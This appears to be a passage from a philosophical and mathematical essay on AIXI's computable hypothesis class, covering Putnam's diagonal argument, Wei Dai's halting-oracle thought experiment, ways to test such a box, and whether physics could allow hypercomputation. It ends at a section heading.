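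This is a good defence of how AIXI acts on its beliefs, since someone who is 95 per cent sure that a mushroom is deadly should not taste it to find out. It is a less convincing defence of the beliefs themselves, because AIXI's 95 per cent in the example came from the choice of a programming language and not from any evidence. Hutter originally asked about an agent with no idea what kind of world it was in. But if Wyeth is right, whoever chooses the language must already know something about the world, and AIXI is ideal only in that it makes the best use of the beliefs it is given.

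## Which possibilities does AIXI rule out, and why?

The choice of universal machine affects how much weight AIXI gives to each environment, but not which environments get any weight. An environment belongs to the hypothesis class if it meets two conditions. First, some program must be able to approximate, from below, the probability of any finite sequence of percepts given the agent's actions. Second, the percepts up to any step must not depend on actions the agent takes later. The second condition excludes only oddities, such as a lever that gives a reward today because of what the agent will do tomorrow. The disagreement about AIXI concerns the first condition.

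### What the class contains

The class of environments that a program fed with coin flips can produce includes every deterministic world that a computer could simulate, fair and biased coins, a radio signal with static, a chess opponent who blunders one move in ten, and any physical theory whose laws and probabilities a computer can calculate. It also includes environments that may stop sending percepts.

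The only environments in the class that are not fully computable are those that may stop sending percepts. Suppose an environment is certain to return either 0 or 1 next, and a program approximates both probabilities from below. Once the two estimates add up to 0.999, neither can be more than 0.001 too low. We can therefore tell how accurate the estimates are, which makes the probabilities computable. The same reasoning applies to any environment in the class that is certain to keep sending percepts.

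Chaitin's constant $\Omega$ illustrates the boundary of AIXI's class. It is the probability that a random program halts, and its first $L$ binary digits are enough to determine which programs of up to $L$ bits halt. Like $M$, it is lower semicomputable but not computable. AIXI's class includes a machine that reads coin flips as a program, runs it, and prints 1 if it halts. This machine prints 1 with probability $\Omega$ and otherwise prints nothing. A coin that lands heads with probability $\Omega$ and tails otherwise is not in the class, because approximating the probability of tails from below would mean approximating $\Omega$ from above.

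AIXI's class of environments also excludes halting oracles. Suppose the agent's action is to name a program. A device that returns 1 if the program halts, and otherwise never responds, is in the class, since it only has to run the program. A halting oracle also returns 0 when the program runs forever. Because it always answers, it would have to be computable to be in the class, and it isn't. Even an unreliable oracle that is right two thirds of the time is outside the class. Its probability of answering 1 is $\tfrac23$ if the named program halts and $\tfrac13$ if it doesn't, so computing that probability would reveal whether the program halts.

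The class also leaves out any hypothesis that a particular uncomputable sequence will appear. One such sequence is the halting sequence, whose $n$th digit is 1 if the $n$th program halts and 0 otherwise. This sequence is simple in the everyday sense, since one sentence defines it completely. The class excludes it because Kolmogorov complexity counts only descriptions that a machine can run to produce the object, and no program prints this sequence.

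AIXI still allows for uncomputable sequences in the world. There are so few programs compared with infinite sequences that a fair coin tossed forever produces an uncomputable sequence with probability one, and AIXI gives the fair coin plenty of weight. But it cannot predict, digit by digit, which uncomputable sequence will occur.

### Finite data and infinite sequences

$M$ assigns positive probability to every finite string, including any finite stretch of the halting sequence. But the probability of the halting sequence's first $n$ digits shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, whereas for a computable sequence it never falls below the weight of the sequence's shortest program.

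To see why no uncomputable sequence has such a floor, suppose that coin flips had a positive probability of making the universal machine print the whole of some infinite sequence. Then after some finite run of flips, more than half of all continuations would print that sequence. We could write a program that starts from this run, tries the continuations in parallel, and prints each digit once more than half of them agree on it. That program would print the sequence, so the sequence would be computable.

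The decline can be very slow. To reproduce the first million digits of the halting sequence, a program needs only the number one million and the count of 1s among those digits. It runs the first million programs side by side until that many have halted, then marks the rest with 0. The number one million takes at most about 29 bits and the count about 20, so the probability of these million digits is at least about $2^{-49}$, up to a constant factor that depends on the machine. A typical string of a million coin flips has a probability near $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. For a billion digits of the halting sequence, the same estimate gives $2^{-70}$.

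AIXI gives no finite evidence a probability of zero, but it is certain that there are no halting oracles. If aliens handed us a box that they said was a halting oracle, AIXI would always have some hypothesis that fitted the answers so far, such as a program with those answers stored in a table. But it would never have a hypothesis on which the box would go on being right about every program.

### Why some restriction is unavoidable

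No prior can give positive weight to every possible hypothesis. Weights add up to at most 1, so at most ten hypotheses can have a weight of a tenth or more, at most a million can have a millionth or more, and so on. We could therefore arrange all the hypotheses with positive weight in a single list. Georg Cantor proved that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, so every prior gives zero weight to nearly all of the hypotheses that specify one exact sequence.

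Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, connects this to the philosopher Colin Howson's view of the problem of induction. For Howson, Bayesian reasoning is sound relative to its starting assumptions, but nothing justifies those assumptions absolutely. They have to exclude some possibilities, and choosing which ones to exclude is a bet about the world.

But the counting argument would allow a prior that includes the halting sequence, so it gives no reason to restrict the prior to computable possibilities. The usual reason is that the reasoner also has to follow some procedure. The best-known argument about what such a procedure can achieve comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

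### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who had spent years trying to build an inductive logic, a formula for how strongly any given evidence supports any given hypothesis. In a paper written in the 1950s and published in 1963, Putnam set two conditions for such a formula. It should eventually detect any computable pattern in the data, because good scientists surely would. It should also be computable, since otherwise it would be "of no use to anybody". He then proved that no formula meets both conditions.

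The proof is a recipe for defeating any computable predictor. Take Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule of the kind that Carnap studied. After $n$ bits, of which $k$ were 1s, it gives the next bit a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ of being 1. To defeat it, we output 0 whenever the rule gives 1 a probability above one half, and output 1 otherwise:

| Bits so far | Rule's probability for 1 | Next bit |
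|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 |

The result is 101010…, one of the easiest patterns to predict, yet Laplace's rule never gives the correct bit a probability above one half. We could repair the rule by adding a hypothesis that predicts this pattern, but the same recipe can be applied to any repaired rule. Suppose we mix Laplace's rule, half and half, with the hypothesis that 1s and 0s alternate starting with 1. The mixture gives 1 a probability of $\tfrac34$ at the first step, so the recipe outputs 0. This refutes the new hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule, so the recipe goes on to produce 01101010…, which alternates from its third bit onwards.

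If a predictor is computable, so is a sequence that defeats it, because a program can run the predictor and always output the bit given the lower probability. The predictor gives each bit of this sequence a probability of at most one half, so it gives the first $t$ bits at most $2^{-t}$. But a predictor with the dominance property cannot let the probability of a computable sequence fall below some fixed positive weight. If that weight were $2^{-100}$, the contradiction would appear by the 101st bit. Leike and Hutter (2015) use this argument in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* to prove that $M$ is not computable.

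So a reasoner that can learn every computable pattern must itself be uncomputable. In his reply to Putnam, Carnap preferred to keep the reasoner computable and drop the requirement that it learn every such pattern. Solomonoff's predictor meets that requirement but is uncomputable.

Putnam thought that scientists could escape the dilemma. They propose hypotheses over time and use the first one proposed that fits the data, and this method will find any true computable hypothesis that somebody eventually proposes. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, replies that the method's success depends entirely on which hypotheses are proposed, and that a Bayesian with access to the same proposals would do just as well. No program can list all the computable hypotheses without also listing some that fail to finish, so scientists who were sure to propose every computable hypothesis,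 and nothing else, would be doing something uncomputable. Either there are computable patterns that science can never discover, or science is uncomputable. Sterkenburg finds both options dubious.

### Levin's larger class

Solomonoff noted in 1964 that a mixture over all computable probability laws is not itself computable. Leonid Levin later found a larger class that contains its own mixture. Enlarging the class helps in a similar way with ordinary functions. Suppose a program could list all the functions $f_1, f_2, f_3, \dots$ whose programs always finish. We could then define $g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$, which also always finishes, so it would have to be in the list. If it were seventh, $g(7)$ would equal $g(7) + 1$, which is impossible. But if the list may include programs that never finish, the contradiction disappears, because $g(7)$ can run forever.

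Levin did the same for probabilities. No program can list exactly the machines that keep printing forever, but a program can list all monotone machines, including those that stop printing. These machines generate the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and a mixture of all of these is also a lower semicomputable semimeasure. AIXI's universal mixture $\xi$ is therefore one of AIXI's own hypotheses. However, the mixture is no longer computable, and its probabilities no longer add up to 1. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, regards it mainly as a formal device for getting a universal element.

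He also points out that Levin's solution for the probabilities of whole strings does not extend to predictions. A prediction is a ratio, $M(x1)/M(x)$. Programs can approximate the numerator and denominator from below, but as both estimates rise, their ratio may go up or down. Leike and Hutter first proved that the ratio is not lower semicomputable, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof using Putnam's original construction.

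Suppose that some program could approach $M$'s predictions from below. We print 1s until the program's lower bound on the probability of another 1 exceeds one half, which must happen eventually because $M$ learns to predict an unbroken run of 1s. Then we print a 0 and start again with 1s. The resulting sequence is computable, yet it contains infinitely many of these 0s, and $M$ gives each one a probability below one half. But $M$'s predictions converge to the truth on every computable sequence, so the program cannot exist. Wyeth and Hutter report in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that updating AIXI's mixture on evidence often destroys lower semicomputability in a similar way, even if the agent follows a computable policy.

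Sterkenburg considers two ways to defend the restriction to what programs can generate. One is to claim that nature produces only computable patterns, perhaps with some randomness. This claim is hard to evaluate, and Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not, as far as he knows, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

The other defence follows from Schervish's remark. Perhaps the members of the class are rival methods of prediction rather than theories about nature, and *our* methods do have to be computable. The mixture's log loss is never more than a constant worse than that of any method in the class, whatever the data. If the data are uncomputable and the mixture fails, every other method we could have used fails too. This would be a good reason for ignoring halting oracles, because it does not assume that there are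 none.

Sterkenburg finds this defence more promising but rejects it, because the mixture is not a method in the required sense. Someone using $M$ has to issue a prediction at some point, while the approximations are still changing. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable, and Putnam's recipe defeats it. If no computable rule does, we cannot follow the method. Expanding the pool to include all limit-computable predictors doesn't help, since the diagonal argument works again for anyone with a halting oracle, and at every level above that. He concludes that there is no universal method of prediction.

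This objection seems right about methods that people are supposed to use. It is less damaging to AIXI as an ideal, because nobody expects to run it. But a defender of AIXI who gives this answer can no longer argue from our own limits. If the ideal reasoner may do uncomputable calculations, it is no longer obvious why it may not consider uncomputable hypotheses.

### How uncomputable is AIXI?

Leike and Hutter answer that an ideal may be uncomputable, but only to a limited degree. They measure the degree with the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies yes-or-no questions by how many alternating "there is" and "for every" phrases are needed to state them. A question is at level $n$ if both the "yes" and the "no" answer can be stated as $n$ alternating phrases, beginning with "there is", followed by a condition that a program can check.

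Level 1 contains the computable questions. The halting question is not one of them, because "yes" means that there is a step at which the program halts, but "no" means that for every step it is still running, which begins with "for every" instead of "there is". The halting question is at level 2, which contains the limit-computable questions. A program can guess "no" and switch to "yes" if the program in question halts, so it changes its guess at most once. Level 2 is the highest level at which an ordinary computer can approach the answers by successive guesses. Whether a program will print forever is a level 3 question, because "yes" means that for every number of symbols there is a step by which the program has printed that many. An oracle for the halting question is enough to compute the answers at level 2, and each further level needs a stronger oracle.

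The value of $M$ for a given string is lower semicomputable, so both this value and $M$'s predictions are within level 2. The predictions stay within level 2 if we rescale $M$ to make up for its missing probability. But if we remove the contribution of every program that eventually stops printing, the result is not limit computable for some universal machines, because we would have to know which programs stop.

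For AIXI itself, Leike and Hutter give the following upper limits:

| Version of AIXI | Exactly the best action | Within a small margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| Endless future, counting only futures that never end | Level 4 | Level 3 |
| Endless future, counting each reward as it arrives | Level 3 | Level 2 |

The middle row is Hutter's original infinite-horizon definition, and for some universal machines even the margin does not make it limit computable. This definition can also make an agent choose the smaller reward, because it counts only futures that never end. Suppose that pulling the left lever brings a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while pulling the right lever brings a reward of 0.01 and the world continues with zero reward forever. An agent that knows this and uses the infinite-horizon definition pulls right. An agent that counts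 each reward as it arrives pulls left. The margin can shrink towards zero over time without making the agent any harder to compute.

No version of AIXI is computable, whatever universal machine it uses. The proof is Putnam's argument again, with rewards in place of bits. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Then there would be a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever once it does anything else. This environment would have some weight in the mixture, say $2^{-50}$. AIXI would always receive a reward of 0 in it. Because AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value becomes accurate, that estimate would eventually fall below $2^{-50}$. But the environment would have predicted every percept correctly, so its weight would still be at least $2^{-50}$, and a different action would be worth at least that much.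 AIXI would therefore prefer an action it does not take, which is a contradiction.

Neither AIXI nor its measure of intelligence is computable, which Genewein and colleagues call the "big crux". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that although $\xi$ is in AIXI's hypothesis class, AIXI itself is not even lower semicomputable. This causes difficulties if an AIXI's environment contains other AIXIs.

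Allowing richer hypotheses can make a reasoner's probabilities impossible to define in arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies priors over sentences instead of sequences, in a language that includes arithmetic. Such a language can express the hypothesis that a box answers every halting question correctly. In a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed in 1982, a sentence of pure arithmetic has probability 1 exactly when it is true. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, so these probabilities lie above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

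Gaifman and Snir avoided this result by asking only for the probabilities of simple statements about observations, but Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the richer language that motivated the work. Their alternative relies on what is provable instead of what is true. The resulting probabilities are still not computable, but their level of uncomputability is fairly low.

Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal must be at least limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer could approximate it and it would be useless as a guide to practice. Near-optimal AIXI meets this standard if it has a fixed lifetime or counts rewards as they arrive. The standard is stipulated and fairly generous, since a limit-computable agent's approximations may be badly wrong for any length of time without any sign of it.

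Leike and Hutter's requirement also justifies AIXI's hypothesis class only in part. It rules out adding every limit-computable environment at once, because Putnam's argument shows that a mixture over all of them would not be limit computable. But it gives no reason to assign a halting oracle a probability of zero. The oracle's answers are themselves limit computable, since one can guess "no" until the program halts and then switch to "yes". We could therefore add the oracle to AIXI's hypotheses as a single extra environment with a small positive weight, and an agent that counted rewards as they arrived could still come within a small margin of the best action while remaining limit computable.

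## Should evidence persuade anyone that a halting oracle exists?

Giving a halting oracle a small positive weight would do little harm to AIXI's mathematics. Whether a perfect reasoner should do so depends on whether evidence could ever make such a device credible. The computer engineer Wei Dai raised this question with a story he posted to a mailing list in July 2005.

Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines that an alien civilization contacts Earth and tells us that some of the universe's physical laws are uncomputable. The aliens offer to sell us sealed boxes that work as halting oracles, each answering one question an hour. They provide a free sample, which nobody may open, and it passes every test scientists can think of. But the AI responsible for protecting Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. Its designers gave it a universal prior, so it assigns zero probability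 to the existence of halting oracles and concludes that the sample has been right by pure chance.

AIXI would not have to attribute the box's answers to chance, because some program always fits the answers so far. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in reply to Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, that Solomonoff's prior is meant to do as well as any computable reasoner, including one who believes in oracles, so AIXI might also predict the box's next answers well. But it would remain certain that the box is not right about every program, and Dai finds this certainty unreasonable.

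### The argument

Dai's case against the universal prior has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a claim is coherent, enough evidence should be able to make a perfect reasoner confident of it.
2. It is coherent to claim that a box answers every halting question correctly.
3. A reasoner with the universal prior gives this claim a probability of zero, and no evidence can change that.
4. A reasoner with the universal prior is therefore not perfect.

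The third premise follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old probability of a claim by a factor that depends on the evidence. A claim with probability zero therefore stays at zero.

Some writers have attacked the second premise by arguing that the halting problem makes such a box logically impossible. *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* examines two such arguments, by Paolo Cotogno and Karl Svozil. Both adapt the proof that no program $H$ can solve the halting problem, in which a program $D$ does the opposite of whatever $H$ predicts $D$ will do. If the aliens' box replaces $H$, $D$ has to consult the box, so it is no longer an ordinary program and has no number in the list of Turing machines. The aliens promised correct answers only about ordinary programs, so there is no contradiction. There would be a contradiction if they had also promised correct answers about machines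 that consult the box.

The first premise is harder to defend. No prior can satisfy it literally, because there are uncountably many infinite sequences and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many of them. We could restrict the premise to claims that someone can state in a finite number of words, which include the claim about the box. These claims fit in a single list, so the counting argument no longer applies. Dai doubted that a prior could satisfy even this restricted premise, because he expected every more powerful prior to exclude some still more powerful device.

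He ended with three possible explanations and did not choose between them. Induction may be impossible to formalise, or it may be possible but nobody has found the right way to do it. Or our intuition may be mistaken, and the scientists in the story should not have been impressed by the box.

### What tests could show

The scientists can in principle check a "halts" answer by running the program, though they may have to wait longer than the age of the universe. To check a "never halts" answer they need a proof, which they often will not have. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil, 2007) points out that no proof system a computer can use will prove, for every program that runs forever, that it never halts. If one did, we could solve the halting problem by running a program while searching for a proof that it never halts.

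The scientists can still learn a lot from the box by asking questions whose answers combine into something they can check. Suppose they want a factor of 143 that is four binary digits long. They write a program that tries every four-digit binary number beginning with 11, halts if it finds one that divides 143, and otherwise loops forever. The box answers "halts". They ask the same question about numbers beginning with 111, and the box answers "never halts", so the factor must begin with 110. When they ask about 1101, the box answers "halts". In decimal, 1101 is 13, and the scientists can check that 13 times 11 is 143.

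The same method works for numbers that nobody on Earth knows how to factor. The scientists pick two random primes of 2,048 binary digits each and multiply them. Each answer from the box reveals one binary digit of a factor, so finding the whole factor takes about 2,048 queries, or 85 days at one an hour. A single division then confirms the result in a fraction of a second. The division also checks the "never halts" answers, since almost any wrong answer would lead to a number that is not a factor.

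A box that flipped coins would pass this test with probability about $2^{-2046}$. A box with a stored list of answers would fail, because there are more than $2^{2000}$ primes of this length and the aliens could not have known which two the scientists would choose. But a large quantum computer would pass, since quantum computers can factor numbers quickly. It would not be an oracle, because an ordinary computer can compute anything a quantum computer can, given enough time.

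Two days after Dai's post, Hal Finney raised a more general worry in *Re: is induction unformalizable?* (2005), which was that P might equal NP. This would mean roughly that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly. Most computer scientists doubt this, but nobody has disproved it. If it were true and the aliens knew the method, an ordinary computer in the box could solve every puzzle whose solution the scientists could easily check. Finney thought this much less philosophically challenging than a real oracle. He added that a box that solved every problem we gave it would probably be worth the money anyway.

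Dai replied that the scientists could use the box to look for a proof that P equals NP, or that it does not. They could ask whether a program that searches through all possible proofs will ever find one, and if so, extract the proof symbol by symbol. He also proposed starting with a random solution and building a hard puzzle around it. If the solution has 300 binary digits and the only known way to find it is to try every possibility, the search would take up to $2^{300}$ attempts, or about $10^{90}$, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. If the box produced the solution in 300 queries, which would take twelve and a half days, it would have to use an unknown shortcut, a fantastically powerful computer, or new physics.

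Testers can also check some negative answers that they couldn't work out themselves. Leitsch and colleagues give the example of asking the box about two networks of points and lines. The box answers that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. To check this, the testers secretly choose one network, shuffle its labels, and ask the box which one it came from. A powerful enough box can always tell if the networks really are different, but it can only guess if they are the same. A false answer therefore has about one chance in a million of passing twenty rounds. Testers can use similar methods to check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take far longer than they have.

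### A rival group of aliens

The logician Harvey Friedman proposed a similar device a year before Dai, in *Crystal Ball Theory* (2004). In his scenario, a crystal ball turns up in the Nevada desert with a keyboard and a message from "Hyperaliens". The ball accepts any Turing machine with at most 100 rules and displays whether the machine will halt. The Hyperaliens guarantee the first 1,000 answers and warn that any attempt to break the shield will destroy the contents.

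There are only finitely many machines of this size, so a finite table could contain all the right answers, and the crystal ball would not have to do anything uncomputable. It could still answer some famous questions. The logician Martin Davis thought he could write a machine within the size limit that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes) is false. Davis (2004), in *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, asked whether anyone would accept an answer of "doesn't halt" as proof of the conjecture. He thought the situation would be different if the aliens explained how the device worked. Friedman replied that suitable tests would make the crystal ball's answer more convincing than anything we know in science or engineering outside mathematics, and that understanding the mechanism might not make it any more convincing.

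The mathematician Timothy Chow replied by imagining a second group of aliens, who tell us that the first group are charlatans who have been monitoring our mathematics and have stored in the crystal ball every answer we can check. The second group instead offers us a conventional computer $10^{100}$ times as powerful as ours. Chow saw no reason to trust one group more than the other. Friedman thought that questions chosen at random would expose a store of prepared answers, and that we could challenge the second group to name a machine that the crystal ball was wrong about.

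Chow (2004), in *Re: Crystal Ball Theory/more*, accepts that randomised tests could confirm that a program does not halt within, say, $10^{100}$ steps. Such tests would show that the device was extremely powerful and roughly how far its power extended, but this limit would always be finite. Chow thinks that no finite certificate could convince us that a program never halts, and so that we could not tell the real oracle from the fast computer.

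He was right about certificates that a computer can check. If every program that runs forever had one, we could search for it while running the program, which would solve the halting problem. Questioning two devices at once is more powerful. *MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan, Vidick and colleagues, 2020) proved that two devices could quickly convince a tester that a program halts, even if running it would take far too long. The devices must not be able to communicate, but they share quantum entanglement, which can correlate their answers in ways no prearranged plan could. The tester turns the program into a game with a question for each device. If the program halts, the devices can win with a probability as close to 1 as we like. If it doesn't, they win less than half the time.

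*MIP<sup>co</sup>=coRE* (Lin 2025) extends this to programs that never halt, using a more general mathematical model of entanglement. In Lin's games, the devices can win with probability as close to 1 as they like if the program runs forever, but less than half the time if it halts. So testers could in principle verify "never halts" answers. Neither Friedman nor Chow could have known this in 2004.

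The method would not help Dai's scientists much. They have one box, but they would need two and would have to be sure that the boxes were isolated from each other. For some programs that run forever, devices limited to the standard model of entanglement cannot win reliably. If such devices always could, a computer could confirm that a program never halts by searching through their strategies. The test therefore works for every program only if nature allows the more general kind of entanglement, and nobody knows whether it does. Lin notes that the known game for distinguishing the two models has around $10^{20}$ possible questions and answers, which is too many for a practical experiment. The scientists would also have to assume that the boxes obey the rules of quantum mechanics, even though the aliens have told them that our physics is incomplete.

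### Could anyone reasonably be convinced?

In 2010, some readers of Dai's story doubted that any test of a sealed box should convince us. The scientists can check a "never halts" answer only if they can prove it themselves, and if they can prove it, so could the aliens. The box could instead contain a computer that runs each program for an extremely long time and answers "never halts" if the program has not stopped by then. This explanation fits the same tests and requires nothing uncomputable, so it seems more probable before any testing.

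Dai answered that if the laws of physics allow halting oracles, building one must eventually become easier than keeping up an ever more elaborate deception. As the scientists rule out more tricks, they should become more confident that the box is real, but under the universal prior the probability stays at zero.

The scientists could catch a computer that gives up after a fixed time. They could write a short program that counts to $10^{10^{100}}$ and then halts, which they know it does even though they could never run it to the end. A computer that gave up after $10^{100}$ steps would wrongly answer "never halts". To avoid this mistake, the box would have to look for proofs as well as run programs. Every ordinary computer gets some halting question wrong, but one that does both for long enough will pass any series of tests whose answers the scientists can check by running a program or finding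 a proof.

How much the tests should persuade someone therefore depends on the probabilities they start with. Suppose a scientist initially gives the oracle a probability of one in a million and a gigantic ordinary computer one in a thousand, and assigns the rest to weaker tricks. If the box passes tests that would defeat all the weaker tricks, the probability of the oracle rises to about one in a thousand, and the computer gets nearly all the rest. The computer is still a thousand times as probable as the oracle, and no test that both would pass can change this ratio. The scientist needs either a harder test or some independent reason to doubt that such a computer could fit in the box.

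Physics might supply such a reason. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information an object of a given size and energy can hold. For a box one metre across with a mass of 10 kilograms, the limit is about $10^{44}$ bits. If the box passed tests that required more memory than this, it could not be an ordinary computer working alone under the known laws of physics, though it could still be in contact with a larger computer elsewhere.

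The scientist in the example was right not to be convinced, but AIXI's reasoning is different. It starts by giving the oracle zero probability, not a low probability that better evidence could raise, so no evidence could persuade it. To that extent, Dai's criticism holds even if the tests he describes should not convince anybody.

Anything that could do AIXI's calculations exactly could also check the box's answers. The difficulty of checking them may be a good reason for people to distrust the box, but it is a poor excuse for AIXI. Suppose we knew the exact value of $M(1)$, the Solomonoff probability that the data begin with a 1. To find out whether some program halts, we write a second program that runs the first and prints a 1 if it stops. We then approximate $M(1)$ from below until the remaining gap is smaller than what the second program would contribute by printing a 1. If the second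 program has not contributed by then, it never will, so the first program runs forever.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel rejected the distinction on which Dai's story depends. In *RE: is induction unformalizable?*, Goertzel (2005) argues that "uncomputable" means the same to a finite mind as "uncomputable with the resources I have", because no evidence it could understand would tell the two apart. He concludes that a correct theory of induction should give both the same probability. However, the two possibilities lead to different expectations about harder questions that we may be able to ask later, for example if we build bigger computers or the aliens let us open the box, even though the evidence so far may fit both equally well. A person deciding whether to rely on the box for such a question therefore has a reason to care which is true.

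Tests also leave room for doubt about ordinary machines. A commenter in *from the weird math questions department* observes that nobody can fully test a sealed adding machine, since it might give a wrong answer for some pair of numbers that nobody has tried. We trust adding machines anyway, because a rule that always adds correctly is simpler than one with a few strange exceptions. Similarly, "it answers every halting question correctly" is simpler to state than "it answers correctly up to some enormous limit". But this simplicity doesn't make the first hypothesis more probable under the universal prior, which counts only descriptions that a computer can run.

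### Is uncomputable physics possible?

A zero probability for the oracle would be easier to defend if we knew that the laws of physics were computable. The physical Church–Turing thesis is the claim that they are. It extends the original thesis from people to nature. David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, has argued that what computers can do depends on the laws of physics and not on mathematics alone, and Bédard adopts this view. If they are right, we need evidence about the world to learn whether halting oracles are possible.

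*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) distinguishes three versions of the physical thesis. The strongest is that every physical aspect of every real system is computable. A weaker one is that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system. The most modest is that a Turing machine could compute every function that a physical computing system computes. Nobody knows whether any of them is true. AIXI's hypothesis class roughly matches the second version, with coin flips allowed, but a working halting oracle would refute even the third.

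Most physical theories describe space, time and fields with real numbers, nearly all of which are uncomputable. If the uncomputable values came only from random starting conditions, they would be no problem for AIXI, because its class of environments already includes an endless series of coin flips. An undecidable question about a physical system doesn't show that its physics is uncomputable either. The Game of Life has simple, computable rules, yet no program can predict for every pattern whether it will eventually die out. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) concludes that such undecidable questions limit what we can know about the universe, but not what the universe can do. Physics would be uncomputable only if its laws required solving an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next.

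Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found something close to this in 1981, in the standard equation for waves in three dimensions. They proved that a wave with a computable shape at the start can have an uncomputable one a moment later. When ripples converge on a point from all sides, the height of the wave there depends on how steep the ripples were as well as how high. Roughly speaking, the starting wave can include a ripple for each program that halts. Programs that take longer to halt get lower ripples, but these are also narrower, so they stay steep. A computer can calculate the starting shape to any accuracy, because the ripples for programs that halt late enough are too low to matter. But when the ripples converge, even the low ones affect the wave's height, so predicting it requires knowing which programs halt.

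Svozil's *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* notes that Douglas Bridges and Roger Penrose objected to this result. Penrose argued that the starting wave is not as smooth as physicists expect a real field to be. The effect also disappears if the steepness of the starting wave has to be computable as well as its height. To use the wave as an oracle, someone would have to produce ripples far smaller than an atom and know that they were exactly right. The theorem shows that a physical equation can have uncomputable solutions, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone could build a halting oracle out of waves.

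Another idea is to fit infinitely many steps into a finite time. Hermann Weyl imagined a machine that takes half a minute over its first step, a quarter of a minute over its second, and so on, so that it completes infinitely many steps in one minute. It could run any program this way and turn on a lamp if the program halted. Svozil writes that no accepted physical principle forbids such a machine outright, since each step might use less energy than the one before. But by about the 150th step, each step would be shorter than the Planck time, about $5 \times 10^{-44}$ seconds, and physicists do not expect their present theories to hold at that scale.

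General relativity suggests a way to build a halting oracle without speeding up the computer. Time passes at different rates along different paths, and in some solutions of Einstein's equations, known as Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, a computer can run forever while an observer waits only a finite time to see everything it does. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if the program halts. If no signal arrives by the end of the wait, the program never halts. Idealised rotating black holes have this property. The computer stays outside, and the observer falls in and sees the whole future of the outside world before reaching a second, inner horizon. *Using Isabelle to verify special relativity, with application to hypercomputation theory* (2012) points out that there seems to be a massive, slowly rotating black hole at the centre of the Milky Way.

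Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects always make the plan fail. A real black hole emits Hawking radiation and eventually evaporates, so it does not last long enough. Surrounding it with radiation at its own temperature could keep it from evaporating, but the computer would be in that radiation too. Over an infinite time, the computer is certain to meet a particle energetic enough to destroy it, even though such particles are rare. Anti-de Sitter space, another Malament–Hogarth spacetime, has no black hole, but the computer's own path exposes it to heat, with the same result.

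They estimate that the logarithm of the computer's lifetime is about $E/T$, where $E$ is the energy it can withstand and $T$ is the temperature of the radiation, in suitable units. If $E$ is 100 times $T$, the lifetime is enormous but finite, roughly $e^{100}$, or $3 \times 10^{43}$, units of time. The argument is not quite a proof, because it relies on unproven conjectures about quantum gravity to exclude black holes that never evaporate completely. It also doesn't cover observers who exist only as information and could travel at the speed of light.

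If Borsten and Kim are right, such a device would be a good example of the impostor the scientists have to worry about. The observer would take silence to mean that the program never halts, but the computer might have been destroyed before the program finished. The device would be wrong only about programs that would have halted after then.

These objections apply to particular designs. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) recommends staying agnostic about whether someone will find a cleverer one. *Provability vs. Execution* reports that nobody has shown any proposed design to be physically realisable, but gives the Church–Turing thesis as the reason, which assumes what is in dispute. The failures so far justify assigning uncomputable physics a low but nonzero probability.

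Evidence about physics could also persuade us in a way that tests of a sealed box cannot. Scientists might open the box, discover a new law of nature, confirm it in many unrelated experiments, and deduce from it that the box answers every halting question. A contributor to *Church-Turing hypothesis*, an exchange on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, objects that this would not verify the box, since evidence for a physical theory is never conclusive. But the evidence that an ordinary computer will do what its designers expect is also inconclusive, and people reasonably rely on it every day. AIXI could come to trust the computer on such evidence, but it could never believe that the box is an oracle.

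## Does AIXI predict or act worse in an uncomputable world?

AIXI can never come to believe that a box is a halting oracle, but this does no harm if it changes neither what AIXI predicts nor what it does. Yudkowsky defended Solomonoff's prior along these lines in his 2009 exchange with Dai, writing that the prior competes with every computable way of reasoning about the universe rather than assuming that the universe is computable. A person reasoning about uncomputable physics is presumably still following a computable procedure, and that procedure is one of the programs in the mixture.

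Rathmanner and Hutter defend the same hypothesis class on other grounds. They argue that an algorithm can usually reproduce any system with precise rules, and that every physical system we know of is computable. They conclude that the class includes essentially any natural environment we can conceive of. A working halting oracle would refute this argument but not Yudkowsky's, because he treats the programs in the mixture as methods of reasoning rather than possible worlds. His defence needs only the original Church–Turing thesis, which is about what people can compute, and not the physical version, which is about nature.

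### Why no computable predictor does much better
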